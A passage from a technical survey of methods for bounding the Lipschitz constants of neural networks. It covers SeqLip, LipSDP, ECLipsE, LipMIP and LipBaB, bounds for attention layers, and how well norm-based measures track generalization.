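The product bound assumes that each layer's output can point in the direction that the next layer stretches most. SeqLip, the second algorithm of Scaman and Virmaux, checks how far the activations can bring this about. It begins by letting every unit have any slope between 0 and 1, whether or not some input produces that combination of slopes. Searching all combinations in all layers at once would take too long, so SeqLip splits each matrix by its singular value decomposition, $W_k=U_k\Sigma_kV_k^\top$, and treats one layer of activations at a time:

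$$K\le\prod_{k=1}^{L-1}\ \max_{D_k}\big\|\tilde\Sigma_{k+1}V_{k+1}^\top D_kU_k\tilde\Sigma_k\big\|_2.$$

Here $D_k$ is a diagonal matrix of slopes, and $\tilde\Sigma_k$ is $\Sigma_k$ for the first and last matrices. For the others, $\tilde\Sigma_k$ is the square root of $\Sigma_k$, because each of them appears in two factors.

Suppose one singular value dominates in every matrix. The output of matrix $k$ then points along a single direction $u$, and matrix $k+1$ responds only to the component along a direction $v$. The activations between them contribute the factor

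$$\max_{D}\Big|\sum_jD_{jj}\,u_jv_j\Big|,$$

where the maximum comes from keeping either all the positive products $u_jv_j$ or all the negative ones. For two random directions in a wide layer, the positive products sum to about $1/\pi$. One can see this by replacing the entries with independent standard normal variables $U$ and $V$, for which the positive part of $UV$ has mean $\frac12\,\mathbb E|U|\,\mathbb E|V|=\frac12\cdot\frac2\pi$. Without the activations, the two directions would be almost orthogonal, with an inner product of order $1/\sqrt h$. The ReLU thus improves the alignment, but only to about 0.32.

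With five matrices there are four activation layers, so SeqLip would at best lower the product bound by a factor of $\pi^4\approx97$. If the second singular value of each matrix is a tenth of the first, Scaman and Virmaux's theorem guarantees only a multiplying factor of 0.54 per layer for random directions. If it is half the first, the theorem guarantees no improvement.

For a two-layer network, SeqLip returns the steepest slope over all activation patterns, which in the example is the exact constant. Exhaustive search is practical up to about 20 units per layer, or a million patterns. For wider layers, Scaman and Virmaux use gradient ascent, which can miss the maximum. Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019) note in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* that the result may then be below $K$, though Scaman and Virmaux report an error of at most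 1% wherever they could check. On AlexNet, an early image classifier, the search used only the 200 largest singular values of each matrix and lowered the estimate from 36.2 million to 5.45 million, which is therefore not a guaranteed bound.

Another method uses the same range of slopes without any search. Combettes and Pesquet write each diagonal matrix as $D=\frac12(I+Z)$, where the entries of $Z$ lie between $-1$ and 1. For two layers this gives

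$$\|W_2DW_1\|_2\le\tfrac12\big(\|W_2W_1\|_2+\|W_2\|_2\|W_1\|_2\big),$$

or 4.76 in the example. In the first term the two matrices are multiplied before taking the norm, so opposing weights can cancel. With more layers the expansion has $2^{L-1}$ terms, which is 1,024 for ten hidden layers and about $10^{15}$ for fifty. Pintore and Després (2024), in *Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, tighten this bound for distances in the 1-norm or max norm by multiplying matrices of absolute values within each term. For the max norm, the example then has a bound of 6, between the true constant of 5 and the path norm of 8.

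### LipSDP for one hidden layer

LipSDP, the method of Fazlyab and colleagues, replaces the search over slopes with a convex problem. Take two inputs and let $u$ be their difference. The inputs to the hidden units differ by $z=W_1u$, because the biases cancel. Let $a$ be the difference between the units' outputs. The ReLU never falls and never rises faster than its input, so $a_j$ lies between 0 and $z_j$. As a quadratic inequality,

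$$a_j(z_j-a_j)\ge0.$$

To prove that $K\le\sqrt\rho$, one must show that $\|W_2a\|^2\le\rho\|u\|^2$ for every pair of inputs. LipSDP gives each hidden unit a multiplier $t_j\ge0$ and asks whether

$$\|W_2a\|^2-\rho\|u\|^2+2\sum_jt_j\,a_j(z_j-a_j)\le0$$

for all vectors $u$ and $a$, including those that no pair of inputs produces. If so, the bound follows, since the sum is never negative for a real pair. With $T$ the diagonal matrix of multipliers, the condition says that

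$$\begin{pmatrix}-\rho I&W_1^\top T\\TW_1&W_2^\top W_2-2T\end{pmatrix}$$

has no positive eigenvalue. The matrix is linear in $\rho$ and $T$, so finding the smallest $\rho$ is a semidefinite program. For activation functions with slopes between other limits $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the inequality for each unit becomes $(a_j-\alpha z_j)(\beta z_j-a_j)\ge0$, and the rest of the argument is the same.

In the example, the best multipliers are about 1.76, 2.56 and 2.40, and the bound is 3.68, only 2% above $K$. Setting every multiplier to $\|W_2\|_2^2$ proves the product bound, so the LipSDP bound is never larger. For a two-layer network with one output, LipSDP is equivalent to the semidefinite relaxation behind the factor of 1.25 in the previous section. Its bound therefore exceeds the steepest slope over all activation patterns by at most about 25%.

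Some of those patterns may be impossible, but LipSDP cannot exclude them. For example, the function $\sigma(5x)-\sigma(3x)$ has Lipschitz constant 2 because its two units switch on together. LipSDP gives 5, the slope with only the first unit active. The product bound after the best rescaling of the units gives 8, because it also allows the second unit a slope of $-1$.

LipSDP improves on the product bound because it can rescale individual units and because it uses the fact that the activation's slopes are never negative. Suppose we know only that the activation function is 1-Lipschitz, so that $a_j^2\le z_j^2$. Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025), in *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*, state that LipSDP then splits into one problem per layer, whose solutions are the squared spectral norms. This gives the product bound, which is optimal only if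 all multipliers within a layer must be equal. If they can differ, the program finds the smallest product bound that rescaling individual units can achieve, which is $\sqrt{34}\approx5.83$ in the example. Rescaling therefore lowers the bound from 6.36 to 5.83, and using the sign of the slopes lowers it from 5.83 to 3.68.

### Why the multipliers must be diagonal

Fazlyab and colleagues also proposed a more accurate version with extra multipliers for pairs of units. Their idea was that all units apply the same function, so the slope limits should also hold between units. The inequality they used for units $i$ and $j$ was

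$$(a_i-a_j)\big((z_i-z_j)-(a_i-a_j)\big)\ge0.$$

This is false because the slope limits constrain the ReLU's values at two points, whereas $a_i-a_j$ combines its values at four. *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (Pauli, Koch and colleagues, 2020) gives a counterexample. The units' inputs are $(0,1)$ for one example and $(-1.5,0)$ for the other, so $z=(1.5,1)$ and $a=(0,1)$, and the left side is $-1\cdot(0.5+1)=-1.5$.

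The mistake can make the supposed upper bound arbitrarily small. Pauli and colleagues take the network $\tanh(x+1)-\tanh(x-1)-0.5$, which resembles a cosine near zero and has a maximum slope of about 0.93. Its two units have the same input weight, so $z_1-z_2=0$, and the false inequality then implies $a_1=a_2$. The two units would therefore cancel in the difference between any two network outputs, and the network would be constant. As a result, the program accepts any positive $\rho$.

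The theorem is correct when $T$ is diagonal, and later work uses this version. Fazlyab and colleagues had reported that the version with all the multipliers almost matched a simple lower bound on $K$, but that version can fall below $K$, so the agreement is not evidence that LipSDP is nearly exact.

### Making LipSDP scale to deep networks

For a deeper network, LipSDP adds up the same inequalities over all hidden layers. The matrix has a row for every input and every hidden unit, so 3,072 inputs and ten hidden layers of 1,000 units give 13,072 rows and about 171 million entries. According to Abdeen and colleagues, the computation grows with the cube of the number of hidden units. Fazlyab and colleagues offer a version with one multiplier per layer, which takes less computation but no longer rescales individual units.

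Most entries of the matrix are zero, because the inequalities connect only neighbouring layers. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) uses this pattern to split the large constraint into an equivalent set of smaller ones, so the bound loses no accuracy. EP-LipSDP also keeps the optimal bound, and turns the constraint into an eigenvalue optimization problem, for which gradient-type methods need much less memory than standard solvers (Wang, Seiler and colleagues, 2026, *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems*).

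ECLipsE, by Xu and Sivaranjani (2024), gives up some accuracy to work through the layers one at a time. Let $a_k$ be the difference between the outputs of layer $k$ for two inputs, with $a_0$ the difference between the inputs themselves. Start with $M_0=I$, choose a diagonal matrix of multipliers $T_k$ for each hidden layer, and compute

$$M_k=2T_k-T_kW_kM_{k-1}^{-1}W_k^\top T_k.$$

The slope inequalities imply $a_k^\top M_ka_k\le a_{k-1}^\top M_{k-1}a_{k-1}$, provided the multipliers are small enough for $M_k$ to be positive definite. Chaining these inequalities from the input to the last hidden layer gives

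$$K\le\sqrt{\big\|W_LM_{L-1}^{-1}W_L^\top\big\|_2}.$$

For inputs a given distance apart, $M_k$ describes an ellipsoid that contains all possible differences after layer $k$. The product bound uses a ball instead, so it loses the information about which directions have small differences.

ECLipsE finds each $T_k$ with a small semidefinite program that also accounts for the next weight matrix, but not the later ones. For a single hidden layer, this is the same as LipSDP. Memory use no longer grows with depth, and running time grows linearly. Wang and colleagues report that the bounds are nearly as tight as LipSDP's in experiments.

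ECLipsE-Fast avoids semidefinite programs by setting every multiplier in a layer to $1/\|W_kM_{k-1}^{-1}W_k^\top\|_2$. In the example, the bound rises from 3.68 to 4.82. Syed and Hu show that scaling the multipliers by any number $c$ between 0 and 2 still gives a valid bound. ECLipsE-Fast uses $c=1$, which gives the smallest ball around the ellipsoid, but the final bound depends only on the directions that affect the last layer's output. In the example, the first layer stretches most in a direction that has almost no effect on that output. With $c=1.9$, the estimate for that direction is about five times worse, but the bound on $K$ falls to 3.83.

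Syed and Hu also derive versions with a separate multiplier for each unit. One sets the multipliers from the row sums of absolute values in $W_kM_{k-1}^{-1}W_k^\top$, which avoids computing a spectral norm. On four networks trained on MNIST handwritten digits, the best of the new bounds was 3 to 8% below ECLipsE-Fast's. The row-sum version lowered the bound for a random 100-layer network from 74.57 to 67.64, but gave a higher bound than ECLipsE-Fast on three of the four MNIST networks. Since each formula gives a valid upper bound, one can compute them all and keep the smallest.

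| Method | Work required | Bound in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Product bound | one spectral norm per layer | 6.36 |
| Product bound after the best rescaling | optimization over one factor per hidden unit | 5.83 |
| ECLipsE-Fast | one spectral norm per layer and a recursion | 4.82 |
| Combettes and Pesquet | $2^{L-1}$ products of norms | 4.76 |
| ECLipsE-Fast with $c=1.9$ | the same recursion for several values of $c$ | 3.83 |
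| LipSDP and ECLipsE | one large semidefinite program, or one small one per hidden layer | 3.68 |
| SeqLip | up to $2^h$ patterns per hidden layer | 3.61 |

The ranking in the lower rows can change with depth. SeqLip is exact here only because the network has a single hidden layer and some input produces its steepest activation pattern.

### Dead units, biases and scaling

Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, trace the looseness of the product bound to several causes and build a small network for each. Their example of a dead unit, one that is never active, is

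$$\sigma\big(-1000\,\sigma(1000x)\big).$$

The inner ReLU's output is never negative, so the outer ReLU never switches on. The function is therefore zero everywhere, but its product bound is a million. LipSDP does not help, because it allows both units to have a slope of 1. In larger networks, deciding whether a unit ever switches on is the NP-hard problem behind the previous section's results on approximation.

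Biases are a second cause. Take 100 hidden units with a single input,

$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{100}(-1)^j\,\sigma(x+b_j).$$

If all the biases are equal, the units cancel in pairs and $K=0$. If the biases alternate between 1 and $-1$, only the 50 units with bias 1 are active for $x$ between $-1$ and 1, and $K=50$. The weights are the same in both cases, so any method that bounds $K$ using only weights and slopes must return at least 50 for both. LipSDP returns exactly 50, while the product bound is 100. LipSDP has therefore found the largest $K$ over all biases, but the network's actual biases may be very different from the ones that produce it. In deeper networks, such overestimates can multiply from layer to layer.

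Bad scaling between layers is easier to fix. As shown earlier, rescaling individual ReLU units can inflate the product bound without changing the function, so one can search for the rescaling that minimizes the bound. Kuang and colleagues did this by using a standard optimizer to adjust one factor per hidden unit. Their network was an MNIST classifier with two hidden layers of 100 units, trained to at least 97% accuracy on new images.

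| Method | Bound on $K$ | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Product bound | 26.78 | not reported |
| Product bound after rescaling | 21.94 | 31 seconds |
| ECLipsE | 17.88 | 4 minutes 46 seconds |

Rescaling achieved 54% of ECLipsE's reduction in about a ninth of the time. Every rescaling gives a valid bound, so one can stop the search at any point. Kuang and colleagues report that the difference between the rescaled product and the semidefinite bounds almost disappears in other cases, such as networks trained with an adaptive optimizer. They did not compute the true constant, so the comparison doesn't show how far 17.88 is from it.

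Rescaling hidden units can't always make the product bound exact. Suppose one linear layer stretches the first coordinate tenfold and rotates the result by 45 degrees, and the next layer rotates it back and undoes the stretch. Together they compute the identity, so $K=1$, but the product bound is 10, and no rescaling of the two hidden units lowers it. Kuang and colleagues prove that, for linear layers whose product is the identity, the bound is exact only if every matrix stretches all directions equally.

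### Polynomial optimization and local bounds

Latorre, Rolland and Cevher (2020), in *Lipschitz constant estimation of Neural Networks via sparse polynomial optimization*, write the slope of the network as a polynomial. For the example and the max norm, it is

$$3s_1v_1+2s_2v_2+s_3(-2v_1+v_2),$$

where $s_j$ is the slope of unit $j$, between 0 and 1, and $v$ is the direction of movement, with entries between $-1$ and 1. The maximum is 5, the true constant in that norm. Finding such a maximum is NP-hard in general, so they bound it with convex programs that become larger and tighter as one allows polynomials of higher degree. When each unit has few connections, many terms drop out. But the slopes can again vary freely, so the method is no better informed about biases than LipSDP.

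Methods for local Lipschitz constants do use the biases. Bound propagation starts from a limited set of inputs and computes, layer by layer, a range for the input to each unit. A unit has slope 1 if its range is entirely positive, slope 0 if it is entirely negative, and an uncertain slope otherwise. For example, if both inputs of the three-unit network lie between $-1.2$ and $-0.8$, the first two units are off and the third receives between 0.4 and 1.6. All slopes are known, so the local constant is exactly $\sqrt5\approx2.24$.

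Bound propagation also detects the dead unit above immediately, for any range of inputs. But the ranges generally widen as the set of inputs grows. If both inputs can lie anywhere between $-10$ and 10, all three units of the example have an uncertain slope, and the method cannot rule out any slopes. Kuang and colleagues therefore regard local bounds as a different kind of result. Local bounds take little compute and are accurate around a single image, but they do not give a useful guarantee for all inputs.

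### Self-attention

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that the standard dot-product attention in transformers has no finite Lipschitz constant if tokens can be arbitrarily large, so even a loose global bound is impossible. Attention takes weighted averages, using the softmax function to turn inner products between tokens into positive weights that sum to 1.

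Two tokens with one coordinate each show the problem. Let them be $x_1$ and $x_2=t$, and set all the layer's weights to 1. The new value of the first token is

$$y_1=\frac{e^{x_1^2}x_1+e^{x_1t}\,t}{e^{x_1^2}+e^{x_1t}}.$$

At $x_1=0$ both tokens have weight $1/2$. Increasing $x_1$ by a small $\varepsilon$ raises the weight of the second token by about $\varepsilon t/4$, and since that token is a distance $t$ away, this moves the average by about $\varepsilon t^2/4$. The first token's own movement adds $\varepsilon/2$, so the total slope is $\frac12+\frac{t^2}4$, which is 25.5 for $t=10$ and about 2,500 for $t=100$. With more tokens, the variance of the tokens under the attention weights replaces $t^2/4$ and can be arbitrarily large.

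Dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant on unbounded inputs because it multiplies tokens by one another, whereas an ordinary layer multiplies them by fixed weights. AutoLip fails for the same reason, since the derivative of a product of two unbounded variables has no maximum. The softmax does not cause the problem, as Luo and colleagues confirm that its own Lipschitz constant is only $1/2$.

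One remedy is to bound the Lipschitz constant only over tokens of norm at most $R$. For fixed weights and a fixed number of tokens, this constant grows at most like $R^2$. The generalization bound of Sakai and Imaizumi relied on a restriction of this kind.

Kim and colleagues instead changed the attention step so that it multiplies two tokens by the same matrix and scores them by minus the squared distance between the results. A distant token receives almost no weight, so it can't move the average much. In the two-token example, the slope of $y_1$ with respect to $x_1$ never exceeds about 1.3, however large $t$ is. The global bound is finite but grows with the number of tokens $N$, roughly like $\sqrt N\log N$ in Euclidean distance, so it is weaker for longer texts.

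## Measured gaps between the upper bounds and the true constant

Comparing upper bounds shows which is smallest, but not how far it is above the Lipschitz constant $K$. Measuring that gap requires the exact value of $K$, which researchers have computed for networks with up to about a hundred hidden units. For larger networks, they compare the upper bound with the largest gradient norm they can find.

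### Grid search with two inputs

$K$ is the largest gradient norm, so for a network with two inputs one can evaluate the gradient on a fine grid and take the maximum. Scaman and Virmaux consider this practical up to about five inputs. Gradient ascent can't replace the grid search because the gradient norm of a ReLU network is constant on each linear region, so its own gradient there is zero.

They trained ReLU networks with 20 units per layer on 15,000 points from a random smooth function of two variables, and compared the grid maximum with three bounds:

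| Layers | Grid search | SeqLip | Product bound | Product of Frobenius norms | Product bound ÷ grid search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.56 | 21.5 | 33.0 | 648 | 5 |
| 5 | 7.10 | 72.9 | 134 | 4,283 | 19 |
| 7 | 6.51 | 130 | 295 | 22,341 | 45 |
| 10 | 17.1 | 2,463 | 19,248 | 7.3 million | 1,126 |

As depth increases from 4 to 10 layers, the grid value rises by a factor of 2.6 and the product bound by a factor of 583, so the overestimate grows by a factor of about 2.5 per added layer. At ten layers, SeqLip lowers the product bound by a factor of 7.8. If the directions were random and each layer had one dominant singular value, SeqLip would lower the bound by a factor of $\pi^9$, or about 30,000, so these trained layers are far from that ideal case.

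A grid can miss a narrow linear region, so its maximum is a lower bound on $K$, and the last column may be somewhat too high. Other searches find smaller slopes. Simulated annealing, a random search that sometimes accepts a worse point to escape a local maximum, found a slope of only 5.77 in the ten-layer network. The training points alone gave 10.04.

### LipMIP

With more inputs, an exact method has to work with activation patterns instead of individual points. LipMIP, by Jordan and Dimakis, expresses the problem as a mixed-integer program, which maximizes a linear function under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers.

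The program first encodes the forward pass. Let $z$ be the input to a hidden unit, and suppose that bound propagation has shown that it lies between $l<0$ and $u>0$. A variable $a$, which must be 0 or 1, records whether the unit is active:

$$l(1-a)\le z\le ua.$$

If $a=1$, then $z$ can't be negative, and if $a=0$, it can't be positive. The unit's output is $az$, a product of two unknowns, which a linear program can't contain. But four linear inequalities force a new variable $y$ to equal it:

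$$la\le y\le ua,\qquad z-u(1-a)\le y\le z-l(1-a).$$

At $a=0$ the first pair gives $y=0$, and at $a=1$ the second pair gives $y=z$.

The backward pass is encoded the same way. The chain rule starts at the output and multiplies the derivative at each hidden unit by that unit's $a$, which takes four more inequalities per unit to encode. Both passes share the variables $a$, so every gradient the program allows belongs to some input in the region. LipSDP and SeqLip don't link the two passes this way, so they can't exclude activation patterns that no input produces.

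At $z=0$ the constraints allow both values of $a$, so LipMIP can return a wrong slope there, just as the chain rule can. This happens only for exceptional weight settings.

LipMIP needs $l$ and $u$, so it requires a bounded region. It computes $K_1$ and $K_\infty$, the constants for the 1-norm and the max norm, because these lead to linear objectives. For example, $K_\infty$ is the largest sum of absolute gradient entries.

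Stopping the solver early still gives a valid upper bound, but it may save little time. On one set of random networks, the solver took an average of 363 seconds to finish, 356 seconds to guarantee an error of at most 10%, and 133 seconds to guarantee an error of at most 100%.

### The test on handwritten 1s and 7s

Jordan and Dimakis used LipMIP to measure the errors of other methods. They trained 20 networks with 784 inputs and three hidden layers of 20 units to tell MNIST 1s from 7s. For each network they computed $K_\infty$ on 20 small regions, in which each pixel value could differ by at most 0.1 from its value at a random centre. In a second test, they trained networks with 10 inputs and hidden layers of 20, 30 and 20 units on synthetic data, and computed $K_\infty$ over the whole unit cube.

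| Method | Error on MNIST | Error on synthetic data |
|---|---|---|
| Largest of 1,000 sampled gradients | −42% | −33% |
| CLEVER | −37% | +28% |
| Linear relaxation of LipMIP | +39% | +362% |
| FastLip | +63% | +388% |
| LipSDP | +114% | +39% |
| SeqLip | +120% | +99% |
| Product bound | +213% | +997% |

The linear relaxation lets each $a$ take any value between 0 and 1. FastLip applies bound propagation to the gradient. CLEVER samples gradients and extrapolates their maximum with a formula from extreme-value statistics, so its estimate can be above or below the true constant. Here it used 512,000 samples per estimate, but on MNIST it came only slightly closer to the true constant than simply taking the maximum of 1,000 samples.

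LipSDP ranks below FastLip on MNIST but above it on the synthetic data, so the MNIST column does not show that LipSDP is worse in general. Part of the difference comes from the region used in the test. The linear relaxation and FastLip are local methods and lose accuracy as the region grows, whereas LipSDP, SeqLip and the product bound cover all inputs whatever the region.

The choice of distance also affects the measured gaps. LipSDP, SeqLip and the product bound limit the Euclidean constant, so Jordan and Dimakis multiplied these bounds by $\sqrt d$ to bound $K_\infty$, a factor of 28 for MNIST and 3.2 for the synthetic data. The conversion is exact only if all gradient entries have the same magnitude. If only a quarter of the entries were nonzero, all with equal magnitude, the conversion alone would double an otherwise exact bound, an error of +100%.

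LipSDP's reported error for $K_1$ on MNIST is +16,147%, but most of this comes from a needless conversion. Jordan and Dimakis describe multiplying the Euclidean bound by $\sqrt d$ here too, although that bound already applies to $K_1$ because $K_1\le K$. Dividing by $\sqrt d = 28$ reduces the error to about +480%.

They also ran the invalid version of LipSDP, with multipliers for pairs of units. The valid version can only give equal or larger values.

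### LipBaB and ExLipBaB

*LipBaB* (Bhowmick, D'Souza and Raghavan, 2021) computes exact Lipschitz constants for any $p$-norm, on a bounded region or for all inputs. It uses branch and bound, which divides the inputs into parts, bounds the slope on each part, and keeps dividing the part with the largest bound.

The three-unit example shows how this saves work:

$$f(x)=\sigma(3x_1)+\sigma(2x_2)+\sigma(-2x_1+x_2).$$

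LipBaB bounds the slope on a part by letting every undecided unit have any slope between 0 and 1 and finding the largest absolute value of each gradient entry. With all three units undecided, the first entry lies between −2 and 3 and the second between 0 and 3, so the gradient has length at most $\sqrt{3^2+3^2}\approx4.24$.

| Inputs | Undecided units | Bound on the slope |
|---|---|---|
| all | A, B, C | 4.24 |
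| $x_1<0$ | B, C | 3.61 |
| $x_1>0$ | B, C | 4.24 |
| $x_1>0$, $x_2<0$ | none | 3, exact |
| $x_1>0$, $x_2>0$ | C | 4.24 |
| $x_1>0$, $x_2>0$, C active | none | 3.16, exact |
| $x_1>0$, $x_2>0$, C inactive | none | 3.61, exact |

The search can now stop because it has found a region with slope $\sqrt{13}\approx3.61$, and the undivided half-plane $x_1<0$ has a bound of the same size. LipBaB has therefore proved $K=\sqrt{13}$ after examining three of the six linear regions. With $p$ linear regions, it creates at most $2p-1$ parts. LipBaB uses linear programming in the fourth row to determine that C must be off. The linear programming solver has a small tolerance, so in rare cases it may accept an impossible pattern and report a value above $K$.

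*ExLipBaB* (Splittgerber, 2026) extends LipBaB to every continuous piecewise linear activation function, including max-pooling and MaxMin, which sorts pairs of units by size. On the four ReLU networks from the LipBaB paper, it reproduced the exact Lipschitz constants to more than ten decimal places.

The running times depend on the region and the data as much as on the size of the network:

| Method | Layer sizes, from input to output | Region | Time |
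|---|---|---|---|
| LipMIP | 784, 20, 20, 20, 2 | pixels within 0.1 of a centre | 69 s on average |
| LipMIP | 10, 20, 30, 20, 2 | unit cube | 39 s on average |
| LipBaB | 4, 5, 5, 3 | unit cube | 0.09 s |
| LipBaB | 10, 30, 30, 30, 3 | cube of side 0.1 | 79 s |
| ExLipBaB | 11, 12, 12, 1 | all inputs | 37 s |
| ExLipBaB | 13, 20, 16, 8, 3 | all inputs | 10.9 hours |
| ExLipBaB | 11, 24, 24, 1 | all inputs | unfinished after 12 hours |

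The LipBaB and ExLipBaB times are for Euclidean distance and ReLU networks. With MaxMin instead of ReLU, the last network took only about six minutes. Restricting each input to between −0.1 and 0.1 cut the time to five seconds and lowered the constant from 4.23 to 3.32.

### Exact Euclidean constants

ExLipBaB allows a fairer test of LipSDP and the product bound, because all three can measure the same quantity: the Euclidean constant over all inputs. Splittgerber trained small networks to predict the age of abalone, the quality of wine and the demand for rental bikes:

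| Data and hidden layers | Activation | Exact $K$ | LipSDP | Product bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone; 16, 16 | ReLU | 11.21 | 11.22 | 14.27 |
| Abalone; 16, 16 | MaxMin | 4.49 | 8.83 | 10.41 |
| Wine; 12, 12 | ReLU | 1.74 | 1.84 | 5.86 |
| Wine; 12, 12 | MaxMin | 2.79 | 2.87 | 3.78 |
| Wine; 24, 24 | MaxMin | 4.23 | 4.70 | 6.10 |
| Bikes; 20, 16, 8 | ReLU | 10,802 | 5,895 | 30,848 |

The product bound is 1.3 to 3.4 times the exact constant. These networks have only three or four layers, so the result is compatible with the much larger overestimates at ten layers.

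For the bike network, LipSDP returned a value far below $K$. On the smaller wine network, the same version gave 1.30, also below the true constant, and the table instead shows the result of the version with one multiplier per unit. Splittgerber calls 1.30 implausible but doesn't explain it. The likely cause is the false inequality for pairs of units, which the default version in these ReLU tests again used. The near-perfect result on the abalone ReLU network is therefore weak evidence for LipSDP. Of the four results from valid versions, three have errors between 3% and 11%, and the fourth has an error of 97%.

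### Bracketing the constant of a large network

These methods cannot handle an image classifier with millions of weights. For such a network, $K$ can only be bracketed between the largest gradient norm found at any tested input and an upper bound such as the product bound.

*Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (Khromov and Singh, 2023) compares upper and lower bounds on the Lipschitz constant of ResNet50, a 50-layer residual network, trained on the ImageNet photographs. The bounds differed by about 40 orders of magnitude. The upper bound was already about $10^{27}$ before training.

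Even the lower bound takes a lot of computation. Each photograph has 150,528 input values and the network has 1,000 outputs, so testing all 1.2 million training images takes almost as much computation as training the network. Khromov and Singh tested 200,000 images. To estimate how much accuracy this lost, they computed the gradients of a smaller network, ResNet18, on the full training set. The largest gradient norm among 200,000 random images was on average 11% below the largest in the full set, and among 50,000 images it was 21% below.

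They argue that the lower side is much closer to what they call the effective Lipschitz constant, the largest slope on and around realistic inputs. Three experiments support this:

- With two inputs and 45 training points, the largest gradient at a training point was 135.8. A million points spread over the whole square gave 144.2, while the product bound was 389.1.
- For ResNet18, they averaged pairs of the 1,000 images with the largest gradients. The distribution of gradient norms moved up by less than a factor of 2.
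- For convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, searching for small perturbations that mislead the classifier raised the largest gradient by at most 5%.

This is good evidence about inputs near the data, but $K$ also covers inputs that look nothing like photographs, and sampling can miss steep regions even in small networks. In Jordan and Dimakis's MNIST test, sampling underestimated the true value by 42% within a tiny region. In Splittgerber's larger wine network with MaxMin, the maximum over five million points was 1.63, while the exact constant was 4.23. Errors of this size are negligible compared with a gap of 40 orders of magnitude, but they mean that a sampled maximum cannot serve as a guarantee.

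The lower bound also gives a more plausible picture of late training. According to the slopes that Khromov and Singh fitted for ResNet50, the upper bound grew about twentyfold between epochs 60 and 90, while the lower bound, the largest sampled gradient, grew by about 20%.

When Khromov and Singh varied the width of the network, both the lower and upper bounds usually followed the test loss. This loss often shows double descent, rising with width to a peak near the point where the network can just fit the training data, then falling again. For one series of convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, the largest sampled gradient, which gives the lower bound, was 148 at width 5, 756 at width 10 and 106 at width 40. *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent* (2023) reports the same peak in the upper bound for convolutional and residual networks. An upper bound can thus be too large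 to be a useful estimate of $K$ and still rise and fall with it across networks of the same depth. This agreement is limited, since Khromov and Singh found that the upper bound rose again at large widths for fully connected networks on a small synthetic dataset.

### From small networks to large ones

Exact tests can show that a bound is invalid, as they did with LipSDP, and they measure the error of a valid bound on particular networks. Extrapolating that error to other networks is risky, mainly because they may differ in depth. If the overestimate in Scaman and Virmaux's experiment kept growing by a factor of 2.5 per layer, it would reach about $10^{19}$ at 50 layers. The gap between the upper and lower bounds for ResNet50 is about 21 orders of magnitude wider than that. Part of the difference may come from a lower bound that is too low, but the two networks also differ in width, architecture,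 data and training.

Jordan and Dimakis found that the absolute errors of the fast methods grew as they trained a network with two inputs. When they widened such networks, the exact constant rose only slightly, while the errors kept increasing. A method that looks accurate on a narrow, briefly trained network may therefore be much less accurate on a wide one after long training.

Standard transformer attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs, so Khromov and Singh give only a lower bound for a vision transformer. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) obtains an upper bound for a whole transformer by limiting the vectors that enter attention. It measures a change by the largest root-mean-square change in any token. If the query, key and value vectors have norms of at most $q$, $k$ and $v$ in this measure, attention has a constant of at most $\max(1,\,v\max(q,k))$,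 which is 9 when all three limits are 3. The bound for the whole model combines the constants of the individual steps as AutoLip does, so it also ignores cancellation between branches. Luo and colleagues still describe constraining the Lipschitz constant of transformers as an open problem in their 2026 survey.

Individual components are easier to check. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) finds local slopes of up to 0.4999 for the softmax on attention scores from GPT-2 and 0.4995 on those from Qwen3, just below the proven limit of $1/2$. For two tokens with weights $p$ and $1-p$, the slope is $2p(1-p)$, so it reaches the limit when attention is evenly split and falls to about 0.02 when one token receives 99%. But tight bounds on the components can still give a loose bound on the whole model. In Scaman and Virmaux's ten-layer network, each spectral norm was the exact Lipschitz constant of its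 layer, yet their product was about 1,100 times the largest slope on the grid.

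## Whether norm measures track generalization in trained networks

Defences of norm-based bounds tend to conflate three claims that need separate evidence: that the bound is small enough to guarantee something, that the measure inside it ranks trained networks by how well they generalize, and, most boldly, that small norms cause good generalization. A bound of a billion guarantees nothing, but it may still be larger for the network that generalizes worse. Even if small norms don't cause good generalization, a measure can rank networks correctly because some training setting changes both the measure and the generalization gap. Most of the experiments test the ranking claim.

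### True and random labels

Bartlett and colleagues trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 once with true labels and once with random ones. They used plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights after each small batch of examples, without any regularization. The generalization gap ended near 0.3 with true labels and 0.9 with random ones. The product of spectral norms was larger for random labels and rose together with the gap, whereas the Euclidean norm of all the weights didn't track the gap. The gap levelled off after some epochs (passes through the training data), but the product kept growing. When divided by the margin, the product fell slowly instead.

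The norm grows because the cross-entropy loss, the usual training loss for classifiers, never reaches zero. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, training can still lower the loss by scaling up all the network's scores. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2017) conclude in *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* that the raw norm then mostly reflects how long training ran, so comparing raw norms between training methods is meaningless.

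Margins alone track generalization no better. In the AlexNet experiment, their distributions looked similar for true and random labels until the margins were divided by the spectral complexity. The order of datasets by normalized margin was also plausible. Normalized margins were much larger for MNIST digits than for CIFAR-10. For CIFAR-100, which has the same kind of images as CIFAR-10 but in 100 classes, they were almost as small as for CIFAR-10 with random labels. Weight decay made no visible difference to the margins.

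Neyshabur and colleagues ran a similar test on VGG, another convolutional network, with CIFAR-10 subsets of different sizes. They divided four measures by the margin: the product of Frobenius norms, the product of spectral norms, the path norm with absolute weights, and the path norm with squared weights. All four were higher for random labels than for true labels, and the difference widened as the training set grew. A capacity measure should behave this way, since the network has to memorize each extra random label separately.

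A subtler experiment trained networks on the same 10,000 correctly labelled images plus a varying number of randomly labelled ones. Every network fitted the 10,000 images perfectly, but test error and the norms both rose with the number of random labels.

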